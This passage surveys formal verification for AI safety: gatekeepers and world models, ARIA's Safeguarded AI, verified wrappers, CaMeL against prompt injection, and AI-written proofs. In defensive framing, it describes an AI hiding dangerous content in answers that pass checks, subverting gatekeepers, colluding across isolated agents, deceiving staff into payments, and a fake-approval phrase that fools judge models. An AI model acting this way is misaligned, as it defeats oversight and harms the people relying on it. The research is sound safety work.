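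Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. She concedes that the simplification had no certified limit on its error. The example shows that a rough model can be enough to win games, but a safety guarantee requires more than that.

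A more cautious world model can also lower the speed at which a robot is provably safe. Suppose a robot can slow down by two metres per second every second. From a speed of two metres per second, it needs one metre to stop. If the world model excludes anyone stepping out less than half a metre ahead, the robot can provably avoid a collision at up to about 1.4 metres per second. If the model includes people stepping out at any distance, the only provably safe speed is zero. The second model is sound, but a robot limited to that speed cannot make deliveries.

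In a reply to Ammann's post, a writer who appears to be the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful sound approximations are feasible "risible", and the whole agenda "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it. Another commenter answers that this is unfair to a proposal that is less than a year old and has several funded projects under way. Only a worked example can settle the dispute for a given domain, by showing whether a model can be both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to permit useful work.

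The same critic argues, less convincingly, that monitoring a system for anomalies would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. The guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and a monitor can check this by comparing the model with incoming data. Bremner and colleagues planned to monitor their robot's assumptions for the same reason. If incoming data stopped matching the world model, Ammann would have the system switch to a more cautious way of operating.

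### Certainty, time and hidden messages

Dickson portrays the advocates as promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies to the essay that a guaranteed-safe specification can contain probabilities. This is true of the 2024 paper, whose definition explicitly allows a limit on the probability of failure. But the word "guaranteed" makes this misunderstanding more likely, and a researcher who works on the approach calls it a misnomer in the discussion under Ammann's post.

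Dickson also expects any guarantee to last only a short time. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if the system has a simpler backup controller. At each moment, the verifier has to show only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over. This works for a power grid or an aircraft, where engineers know which states are safe and how to reach them. It is less clear what the backup would do after an AI agent has sent a confidential document to the wrong person.

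Unlike the small agents of machine ethics, a powerful AI might deliberately hide something dangerous in an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposes proving that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or refuse, so it conveys at most one bit of information. If several answers are acceptable, engineers could limit how many the AI can choose from. A choice among 1,024 answers conveys at most ten bits. Few everyday tasks have a single provably correct answer, and one commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work does.

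Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the machine with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. This makes the hardware part of the trusted base, which is everything that is not itself proved but must be correct for the proof to apply to the real system.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but doubts that it will help in time with the world model and the specification, which are harder. Ammann expects AI to draft these too, with people auditing the result. Proofs have since become much easier to produce, as both foresaw. Their disagreement about the world model and the specification remains open, because AI drafting makes both the model and the audit longer.

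### What the DNA machine would have to know

Before the exchange with Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) gave three arguments in *Formal Verification is Overrated* against relying on formal verification for AI safety. He still wants verification to be one method among several, and he maintains Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that checks programs against stated properties.

The argument most relevant to world models is that they move the problem without solving it. Developers now have to convince people that the world model matches reality, rather than that the AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that developers spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

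Hatfield-Dodds's example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis machines, which produce genetic material to order and could help someone make a dangerous virus. He understands Tegmark and Omohundro to want a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, and estimates that producing one would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

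In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro rejects this reading. He says that he and Tegmark assumed a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. The only proof required would be that the machine never makes anything else, even if a powerful AI tries to subvert it. But other advocates have proposed checks that require much more biology.

| Version | What someone has to prove | Where the biology comes from |
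|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's permitted list | the machine makes only sequences on the list | a biosafety board |
| A list of banned pathogens, in Dalrymple and colleagues | the machine cannot make certain pathogens | whoever compiles the list |
| Ammann's screening test | none of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell | a model of how proteins interact at the cell's surface |
| The "bioengineering agent" in Dalrymple and colleagues | the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit | a model that relates molecular structures to disease |

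Hatfield-Dodds's objection does not affect the first two versions, which need no prediction about the human body. It applies fully to the last one, where the world model has to cover pathogens, toxic chemicals and anything else that could damage health. Ammann's test falls between these cases. It is designed to reject too much, including some helpful gene therapies, so that the biological model can be smaller. But it covers only viruses that enter human cells, so it would miss a sequence that is dangerous only because it codes for a toxin.

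The permitted list, like the labels on the aircraft's plans, can be wrong even if the machine provably follows it. The list also blocks any new sequence until the board approves it, which could seriously slow research. It may still be worth having, because the board can spend weeks reviewing a sequence, and a machine that provably follows the list would stop an AI from bypassing the board.

### Opaque weights and verified tools

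Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model has far too many parameters for verification tools to handle. Simplifying the problem by treating the arithmetic as exact doesn't help, because computers round their numbers and the proof would describe a different system.

Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, and both reply that their proposals do not depend on verifying the network. In Omohundro's design, the AI can use any method to find a solution, but it must deliver the solution with a proof that it meets its specification. A *gatekeeper* checks the proof, which takes little computation, and blocks the solution if the proof is invalid. The unmanned aircraft's planner only had to label its plans, whereas Omohundro's AI has to prove that its solutions are safe. However, even a correct gatekeeper would accept a valid proof based on a false world model.

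Finally, Hatfield-Dodds considers proposals to use AI only as a tool that builds verified software. He likes verified software but does not think it can replace work on the safety of general AI. Machine learning exists because it does some things better than explicit programs, so developers who gave it up would fall behind. A tool also soon becomes an agent, because a user can write a trivial loop that asks it for the best next action, carries that action out, and asks again.

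Omohundro answers that people do not need AI with goals of its own, because an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem equally well. This assumes that people can state their problems formally, which Mike Dodds's web browser example gives reason to doubt. Someone who wants advice about a difficult letter cannot supply a formal specification for it. Omohundro also recognizes that small models capable of causing harm may soon run on a phone, where regulators could not easily insist on a gatekeeper. He concludes that society needs infrastructure that such models cannot subvert.

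Ammann makes a narrower claim. She recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but does not think it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The approach is meant to get useful work out of an AI that nobody trusts, without trying to change a powerful AI's goals. In the reply that appears to be by Hatfield-Dodds, the complaint is that advocates describe narrow domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but all of advanced AI when asked why it matters. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow applications could together make a significant difference, especially if they protect infrastructure that a hostile AI or person might attack. But by her own account, the approach does not cover the conversations for which most people use frontier models.

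### A £59 million programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research it considers too ambitious to happen otherwise, backed Dalrymple's ideas with £59 million in a programme called Safeguarded AI. The Next Web reported in April 2024 that ARIA wanted the programme to end with a working proof of concept in one domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain.

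The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, also had a political aim. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that the demonstration was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. One group of teams would develop the mathematics and software, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results to physical systems such as power grids.

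ARIA first dropped the second part, the machine-learning work, for which it had offered a single grant of £18 million with a deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop now seemed likely to appear anyway. He also thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA redirected the money to the mathematical tools.

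In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though it let existing first-phase projects finish. It had originally hoped to show that a gatekeeper is a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, this hope depended on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which rapid progress had disproved. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director.

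According to the May 2026 thesis, the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now aims to let fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, starting with secure software, and to make society more resilient. Physical systems remain a later goal, but the programme is due to end in late 2027. In the November interview, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. Parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control now connect over the open internet, and the firewall would protect those connections.

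ARIA's stated reasons for changing course do not include world models proving impossible to build, so the change does not show that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds were right. It does postpone the demonstration that would have tested their objections. A firewall's surroundings are largely digital messages, which are much easier to describe than a hospital or a human body. The new aim also fits Hatfield-Dodds's view that verified software is valuable but does not make general AI safe. The programme's focus has moved from putting a powerful AI behind a verifier to mainly using AI to help verify everything else. The two aims are still connected, because better security would make it harder for an AI to break into other systems, or for a hostile state to steal an AI.

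In the revised thesis, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme therefore funds work on helping people find hidden assumptions and surprising cases. This is where machine ethics has the most experience. Two such surprising cases are the smart home that refused to evacuate at night and the robot whose proof held partly because the hole was in the way.

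Radu Calinescu of the University of York, who works on SLEEC rules, connects the two fields directly. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists him as the leader of an active project called ULTIMATE. The connection is his work on probabilistic model checking rather than his work on ethical rules. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) introduces ULTIMATE as a framework for jointly analysing several probabilistic models that differ in type and depend on each other. For a hospital robot, one model might describe how often the camera misses a person in poor light, and another how the robot moves through a ward. The chance of a collision depends on both, and existing model checkers cannot handle such combinations. PRISM needed only one model for the robot and the hole because the grid left out everything else.

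## Verified wrappers around an unverified model

Frontier models are hard to verify, and so are descriptions of the world they act in. But ordinary software usually sits between the model and the world, turning the model's output into payments, emails and changes to files, and engineers know how to prove things about ordinary software. Moon and Varshney propose to verify only this layer and to assume nothing about the model. They call this *containment verification* and compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when operators lose active control. The result is a *verified wrapper*, a layer of formally verified software that an unverified model's actions must pass through.

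### A payment limit that holds for any model

Suppose a company lets an agent pay recipients on an approved list, up to £500 per payment. The agent's model can only make requests of the form Pay(recipient, amount). The wrapper sends the money if the recipient is on the list and the amount is at most £500, and otherwise does nothing. Moon and Varshney call the wrapper's output a *boundary event*, which here is either a payment or "no effect".

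A boundary policy is a condition on each step, written Π(s, a, e, s′). Here s is the state before the step, a is the action the model requests, e is the boundary event and s′ is the state afterwards. The company's policy is:

If e is a payment of x to r, then r is on the list and x ≤ 500.

Moon and Varshney write their proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the model as a procedure with no content, so the verifier has to allow for every action the procedure could return. In the payment example, if a request passes the wrapper's test, the payment goes to a listed recipient and is at most £500, as the policy requires. If it fails, no payment is made and the policy doesn't apply. These two cases cover every possible request, so a request for £501 never leads to a payment, even if the model is confused, has read a malicious email, or is far more intelligent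 than the engineers.

Dennis and colleagues did something similar when they tested the unmanned aircraft's agent with random plans, but that agent relied on the labels attached to each plan. The payment wrapper doesn't need a label for the amount because it checks the same number it sends.

### Small payments and dishonest ones

Ten payments of £499 would each satisfy the policy, but they total £4,990. To prevent this, the wrapper must keep a running total T in its state, and the policy needs another condition, such as T + x ≤ 1,000. The table shows what happens when the model makes four requests in a row, all for listed recipients.

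| Request | £500 limit only | £500 limit and £1,000 total |
|---|---|---|
| £501 | blocks | blocks |
| £499 | pays | pays (total £499) |
| £499 | pays | pays (total £998) |
| £499 | pays | blocks (total would be £1,497) |

The spending limit also depends on what amounts a request can contain. If amounts could be negative, a request to pay −£400 would pass both tests and lower the recorded total, so the agent could then spend more. Dafny would still accept the proof, because the recorded total would never exceed £1,000.

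No spending limit can distinguish a dishonest payment from an honest one. Suppose the agent pays a listed supplier £400 for work that was never done, and tells the company that the invoice is genuine. The policy depends only on s, a, e and s′, which could all be the same for an honest £400 payment to that supplier, so it has to treat the two payments alike. The company could require a reason with each request, but the model could write the same reason in both cases. It would be better to look for the job in a database of completed work. That would stop this particular fraud, provided the agent can't alter the database and the people who fill it in are honest.

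*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules such a gate can enforce. The gate must allow or block each irreversible action before it happens, and it must never interfere with an agent that is obeying the rule. Ray proves that the gate can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite moment, and the gate can recognize that moment from the requested action and its record of past ones. A cap on total payments meets both conditions, and so does "send nothing after the user withdraws access". The gate can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because an agent may never confirm a payment that the gate allows, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that would have confirmed it. The company could instead require confirmation before each payment, which is a different rule that the gate can enforce.

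### Matching the proof to the software

The two-case argument is enough for a wrapper of a few lines. For more complicated software, Moon and Varshney prove the policy for a simple abstract model, then prove that the software behaves like that model. Suppose the abstract model stores only the total paid so far, while the software keeps a ledger of every payment. Their states match if the ledger adds up to the total. The software *refines* the abstract model if it meets these conditions:

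- R1: The two start in matching states. Here, the total is zero and the ledger is empty.
- R2: Whenever their states match and the software takes a step, the abstract model can respond to the same action with a matching event, and their states still match afterwards.
- R3: If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching software step obeys the software's policy.

Suppose a programmer mistakenly rounds amounts down to whole pounds before comparing them with the limit. The software would then pay out on a request for £500.99. The abstract model refuses that request, so it has no step that matches the payment. R2 fails, and Dafny rejects the proof.

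The soundness theorem has two assumptions: the abstract model obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions (A1), and the software refines the abstract model (A2). If both hold, every step the software takes obeys the software's policy, whatever supplies the actions.

The software and the abstract model start in matching states (R1). Each time the software takes a step, the abstract model can take a matching step for the same action (R2). From the starting state, these abstract steps form a run of the abstract model, so each one obeys the abstract policy (A1). The software's steps therefore obey the software's policy (R3). Dafny checks both assumptions and the argument that connects them.

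### What still has to be right

The theorem is about events in a formal description of the software. To apply it to a running agent, one also has to assume that every effect the agent has on the outside world corresponds to one of those events. Moon and Varshney call this *effect exclusivity*. It belongs to the trusted base, along with:

- the policy
- the definitions of matching states and matching events
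- the code that turns the model's text into a request of the right form
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

The model, its training and its prompt are not on the list, so a company could switch to a model it knows nothing about without redoing the proof.

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a 100-line or so framework for building agents. To their knowledge, theirs is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. The model can request four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read only files in its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

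Claude models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs, so the researchers used three tests to catch worthless ones before the final check. Each had to be valid Dafny, and each proof had to fail both when its substance was missing and when a language model planted a plausible mistake in it. The researchers ran the process four times, on two agents, and everything passed. They then sent the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it output only permitted events.

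Even so, the tests missed a serious gap. One agent read documents from an approved list. Its policy template had fields for file paths, tool calls and the number of steps, but none for documents. The closest match was the record of tool calls, which also had an approved list. When the Claude model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left this record empty. "Every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded calls, and nothing in the specification limited which documents the agent read. The robot's proof about the second human held by default in a similar way. When the Claude model could not see the code, it used the record to stand for documents, and the tool-call property did restrict the agent. Moon and Varshney recommend also testing that each record can contain something.

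The file rule may also have a gap. As published, it requires each file's path to start with the name of the workspace. If this is a plain text comparison, the path "workspace/../payroll" passes, even though the two dots lead out of the workspace. To prevent this, another component would have to resolve the path before the check. Dafny could not detect the problem, because the software would be doing what the policy requires.

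### When doing nothing is wrong

When a wrapper blocks an action, the system does nothing, which counts as safe in the proof. This is usually reasonable for payments, but doing nothing would have been disastrous for the aircraft with no brakes. Arkin's original ethical governor had the same limitation because it could only veto actions.

De Sanctis and colleagues avoid this with their enforcement software for the rehabilitation robot, published in April 2026. Its design is the closest descendant of the governor's, although they don't cite the governor. It is a separate layer of explicit ethical rules, and the robot's ordinary planning software works without it. Unlike the governor, it gives orders instead of screening proposals. A *monitor* turns sensor data into yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the patient is exercising. An *enforcer* applies the rules to these conditions and produces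 obligations, such as alerting a nurse. An *executor* turns the obligations into tasks, which override the robot's own plans. The rules are in a separate file, so operators can change them while the robot is running.

The team tested the system but did not prove it correct. They generated 750 random combinations of conditions, along with the obligations that should follow from each, and the enforcer produced the right obligations every time. On average, an order reached the robot 76 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and applying the rules took less than two milliseconds of that. The team also tried 110 artificial rulebooks with up to 1,200 clauses each. The time to apply the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but the robot's rulebook has only nine rules.

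These tests bypassed the robot's sensors, and the expected answers came from the same interpretation of the rules that the enforcer uses. They show that the software follows its rules, but they could not expose a bad rule. The rule about exercises may be a bad one. The enforcer considers an exception only if all the exceptions before it also apply, and the exception for physical problems comes last. A patient who is in pain but has done every repetition doesn't qualify for it, so the rule requires the robot to show the next exercise after a minute's rest. De Sanctis and colleagues placed the check for pain after encouragement, to avoid needless interruptions. They say that the robot's main program should deal with severe problems, but the enforcer's rules do not cover that program.

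### What AgentSpec, VeriGuard and CaMeL prove

Other researchers have built layers of rules for language-model agents, and have proved more about some of these layers than others. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules such as "before a transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, ask the user". The evidence for AgentSpec comes from tests rather than a proof. In those tests, its rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code from running.

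In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy as a short program, along with conditions that the program must satisfy, and a verifier proves that it satisfies them. The proof does not show that the conditions are right, and it does not cover the language model that reads the agent's output at run time and fills in the program's inputs. On a benchmark of web tasks, the system still gave the wrong verdict in about 3% to 5% of cases.

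In another benchmark, attackers tried to hijack agents. No attack succeeded against VeriGuard, but none succeeded against a simpler check either, in which the researchers asked a language model whether each action was allowed. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof. Agents using VeriGuard completed more of their tasks than agents using the simpler check, but the benchmark gives little evidence of what the proof contributed.

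CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, defends against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another reads the untrusted text but can't use tools, and can only return a value such as an address. An interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. A hidden instruction can therefore change a value but not add a step to the plan.

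According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and agents perform about as well with it as without it. But CaMeL has no formal proof. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that its plans inherit features of Python that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

### A model checker for an agent's plan

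CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL from September 2026, applies model checking, the verification tradition's main tool, to language-model agents. In CaMeL, a model writes the plan as a short program before the agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues translate this program into a finite set of states and use a model checker to test it against rules written in temporal logic. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a counterexample and the model that wrote the plan tries to repair it.

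One of their plans reads the messages in a channel, has the model without tools find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. One rule requires the recipient of any direct message the agent sends to come from a trusted source. The checker rejects the plan, even if the address is genuine, because anyone in the channel could have planted a false one. Even on 97 ordinary tasks with no attackers, CaMeL and CaMeLoT each blocked 17 plans.

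Because the checker examines the whole plan, it can also enforce some rules that Ray's gate cannot, such as "every incident ticket is eventually resolved or escalated". Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, along with seven unsafe plans that each broke one rule. The checker caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so this gap is expected.

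One of the seven rules is meant to ensure that a human approves before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, but the formula requires only that the agent has *requested* approval. In the plan that Nikolaou and colleagues present as safe, the agent requests approval and disconnects the computer in the next line, without checking the answer. This is fine if the approval tool pauses the plan until someone agrees, but if the tool only sends a request, the agent can satisfy the rule without anyone's approval. The checker can't distinguish these cases because the researchers treat tools as black boxes.

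This is probably as close as anyone has come to using the tradition's method on an agent built around a large language model. The model remains opaque, but its plan is as readable as a BDI agent's. The approach works for tasks that the model can plan in advance. An agent investigating a fault has no complete plan to check, because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last.

### Effects that bypass the boundary

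A wrapper can only control what passes through it. An agent might bypass it through another software library, an open network connection or a bug in the operating system. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for almost a decade and let attackers gain unauthorized privileges. They recommend running the agent inside a sandbox, which limits the damage if something gets past the wrapper.

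A permitted action can also be too broad. If an agent may run any command on a computer, a proof that it took only permitted actions rules out very little. Coding agents need this kind of access for much of their work, so the guarantee is weak for one of the main uses of frontier models.

Limits on individual agents don't impose the same limit on the group. Five agents that may each spend £1,000 can together spend £5,000 on the same supplier, even if every wrapper works perfectly. Developers also can't assume that separate agents will act separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another.

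Agents can also act through people. An agent with a £1,000 cap might write to the company's accountant with a convincing reason to transfer £5,000. Unless messages count as boundary events, the proof doesn't cover what the agent does this way. Counting them doesn't solve the problem, because the policy has to allow some messages and can't distinguish a convincing lie from the truth.

### Which ethical rules fit at a boundary

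Ordinary code can enforce many of the rules that companies give their agents. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined rules for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and nearly all of those needed only simple checks, such as refusing to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. The 74% figure is only a rough guide, because a language model wrote the medical rules.

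The remaining requirements were about tone, making things up, following a set procedure and using common sense. One rule forbids an agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a stricter version that software could enforce, in which the agent can't offer compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". But the agent then couldn't offer compensation to a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

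Each of these agents has a fixed job. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 55 safety and security benchmarks for general-purpose agents and found none with checkable rules that apply across all of an agent's tasks. Wrappers get around the opacity of frontier models, but they do not solve the problem of generality.

A wrapper could use a language model to judge what a message means, but its guarantee would then depend on that judgement. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Software can check the list, but only a fallible judge can decide whether the text contains personal information. In an experiment, Ray added a short phrase to harmful requests, suggesting that an administrator had already approved them. For eight of the eleven models used as judges, the miss rate rose significantly, by 20 to 60 percentage points.

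Wrappers work best for rules about who receives something, how much, in what order, and with whose recorded permission. Some of these rules matter a great deal ethically. For example, a wrapper can require consent before an agent shares medical data, or a person's approval before it deletes anything, as long as the software has a reliable record of either.

A wrapper can't check whether a model is honest, because honesty depends on what the model believes and the wrapper has no access to those beliefs. It can't check intent for the same reason. Fisher, Dennis and Webster could verify that an agent never intends something it believes will lead to harm, because a BDI agent lists its beliefs and intentions. A boundary policy can't express that rule, so wrappers leave out the part of machine ethics that was most about the agent's own choices.

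A wrapper can check for only some kinds of unfairness. If an agent approves loans, the wrapper can count how many it approves for men and for women, because each approval is an action. But if the agent only gives advice, it could steer women towards smaller loans in polite and accurate messages, and the wrapper would let every message through.

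## Proof after AI learned to write proofs

Claude models wrote the proofs for Moon and Varshney's wrapper. A few years earlier, specialists would have had to write them by hand. The most practical objection to verifying anything around a frontier model was that, even where a useful proof was possible, it took so much expert labour that hardly anyone would pay for it.

### What a proof used to cost

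The usual benchmark is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. Its developers proved that its code meets its specification. Their research group, Trustworthy Systems, estimates that the design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years in total. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code, or roughly 350 per person-year. Much of that time went into new research and tools, and the group thinks it could repeat the work in less than 10 person-years.

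microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, gives the cost as less than $400 per line, leaving out the one-off investment in tools. This was good value for software that has to be secure. Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a demanding form of certification that gives less assurance than a proof.

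Few other projects have the resources for such a proof, though. Linux has more than 30 million lines of code, so a similar proof would take over 80,000 person-years if it required the same effort per line as seL4.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced that proof no longer required years of expert effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

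The researchers did not need to invent a specification for each library, because programmers had already written tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project checks open-source software by *fuzzing*, which means running code on enormous numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the part of the library under test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a statement about the compiled program. In essence, it says:

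For every input b smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on b.

A program that exits normally has not crashed, made a memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of its input) or failed an assertion. An assertion is a check that programmers write into the code, for instance that unpacking a compressed file gives back the original. When a test contains such assertions, the theorem covers those checks as well as crashes.

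A fuzzer could never finish checking such a statement, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. A proof covers them all by reasoning about the code instead. Take a program that adds up the n bytes of its input, which sit at positions 0 to n − 1. It starts with i = 0. On each pass it stops if i = n, and otherwise reads the byte at position i and increases i by one. To show that it never reads past the end, one can use an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start of every pass. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n:

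- It holds at the start, because i = 0.
- If the program reads a byte, i is not n, so i is less than n and the byte is inside the input.
- After the read, i has gone up by one, so it is still at most n.

The argument works for every n. If the programmer had written "stop if i > n", the program would read one byte too many when i = n, and the second step of the proof would fail there.

Real libraries contain many loops, most of them far more complicated, and each one needs an invariant. Finding these invariants was a large part of the experts' work, and Claude now does it. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant whose small central program, or kernel, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. It proved the theorem for 239 entry points, which Anthropic said took a few weeks.

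The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A compiled program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, while seL4 needed about 20 lines of proof per line of code. These figures do not show which project was more efficient, because one line of code usually compiles to several instructions and the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what it should, which is a much stronger result than not crashing. microkerneldude complains in *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) that even peer-reviewed papers present such ratios misleadingly.

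### The bugs that stood in the way

A program with a bug can't be proved free of that bug, so trying to prove a program correct is also a way to search for bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write beyond the memory set aside for them. Claude also found errors in programs' logic.

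The team also proved some stronger properties. Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, conforms to the published standard for that format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that the interpreter matches a formal account of Python's behavior. The researchers then ran over 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both this interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed in roughly 850, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. The researchers needed this test as well as the proof because a proof against a formal account of Python cannot reveal a mistake in that account.

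### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem is about a program inside a mathematical model that includes the RISC-V processor design, the relevant behaviour of Linux and a fixed memory limit. The model assumes that the program does one thing at a time and is "static", meaning that all its code is in a single file. Most everyday programs load libraries while they run, and many do several things at once. The guarantee does not cover faults that arise from either, or from hardware malfunctions. It also does not cover any part of a library that the entry points do not reach.

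The choice of processor also matters because a compiler produces different machine code for each kind of chip, and most laptops and servers do not use RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published computer-checked proof about a complete Linux process running an ordinary program on x86, a far more common design that is harder to model. Both projects verify machine code rather than the source code that programmers write, so their proofs do not rely on the compiler being correct. If a compiler introduces a bug, the proof about its output fails.

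Some theorems also became true only after Claude changed the code, so they don't apply to copies of the library without the fix. Claude could not prove others. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those targets, the proofs for libraries that needed no changes, and parts of the trusted base, and has invited others to check them.

### How much people still have to read

These projects depend on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. So people don't have to read millions of lines of proof, as long as they trust the checker and have read the statement being proved.

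The statement to be proved can be very short. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude agents wrote in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean code that people contributed was the one-line statement of the goal. Statements about software are longer, because someone also has to describe the machine and what the software is for.

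*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified Signal's software for encrypted messages. The proved properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. A person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents searched for proofs on their own.

| Project | Length of proof | What people have to get right |
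|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | a one-line statement, and the definitions behind it |
| Signal | 6.5 million lines | about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model |
| 239 fuzz-test entry points | about 180 million lines | the tests, and a model of RISC-V and Linux |

A reviewer could read 26,000 lines, but not quickly, and might well miss a mistake.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving predicted in June 2026 that verified compilers and a memory-safe Linux would exist by the end of 2027. A memory-safe Linux would be a remarkable change from 80,000 person-years, though memory safety is much weaker than the correctness proved for seL4. A verified compiler is Dodds's example of something people know how to specify. Irving added that AI would write part of the specifications. This matters more than the dates, because the checker will accept a valid proof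 of the wrong statement, as the empty record in Claude's specification for PocketFlow showed.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions, as Dodds expected. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification and thinks AI has already made it mainstream. Yet hearing that a system is formally verified does not give him much confidence that it is correct, because people mean so many different things by the phrase.

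### Deductive proof and model checking

The new results are mostly deductive proofs about ordinary software, whereas the verification tradition studies agents that make choices, mostly by model checking. This difference affects how much the tradition gains from proofs becoming easier to produce.

A model checker runs with little help once it has a model and a property. The main obstacle to the tradition's proofs was always the number of states, not expert labour. Bremner and colleagues ran into this problem with their walking robot.

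Heiser (2021) notes in *Verification and seL4* that theorem proving can deal with very large and even infinite state spaces, but is very labour-intensive. Model checking takes less labour but has more trouble with large state spaces. If AI can write the proofs, researchers in machine ethics could use theorem proving where model checking would take too long.

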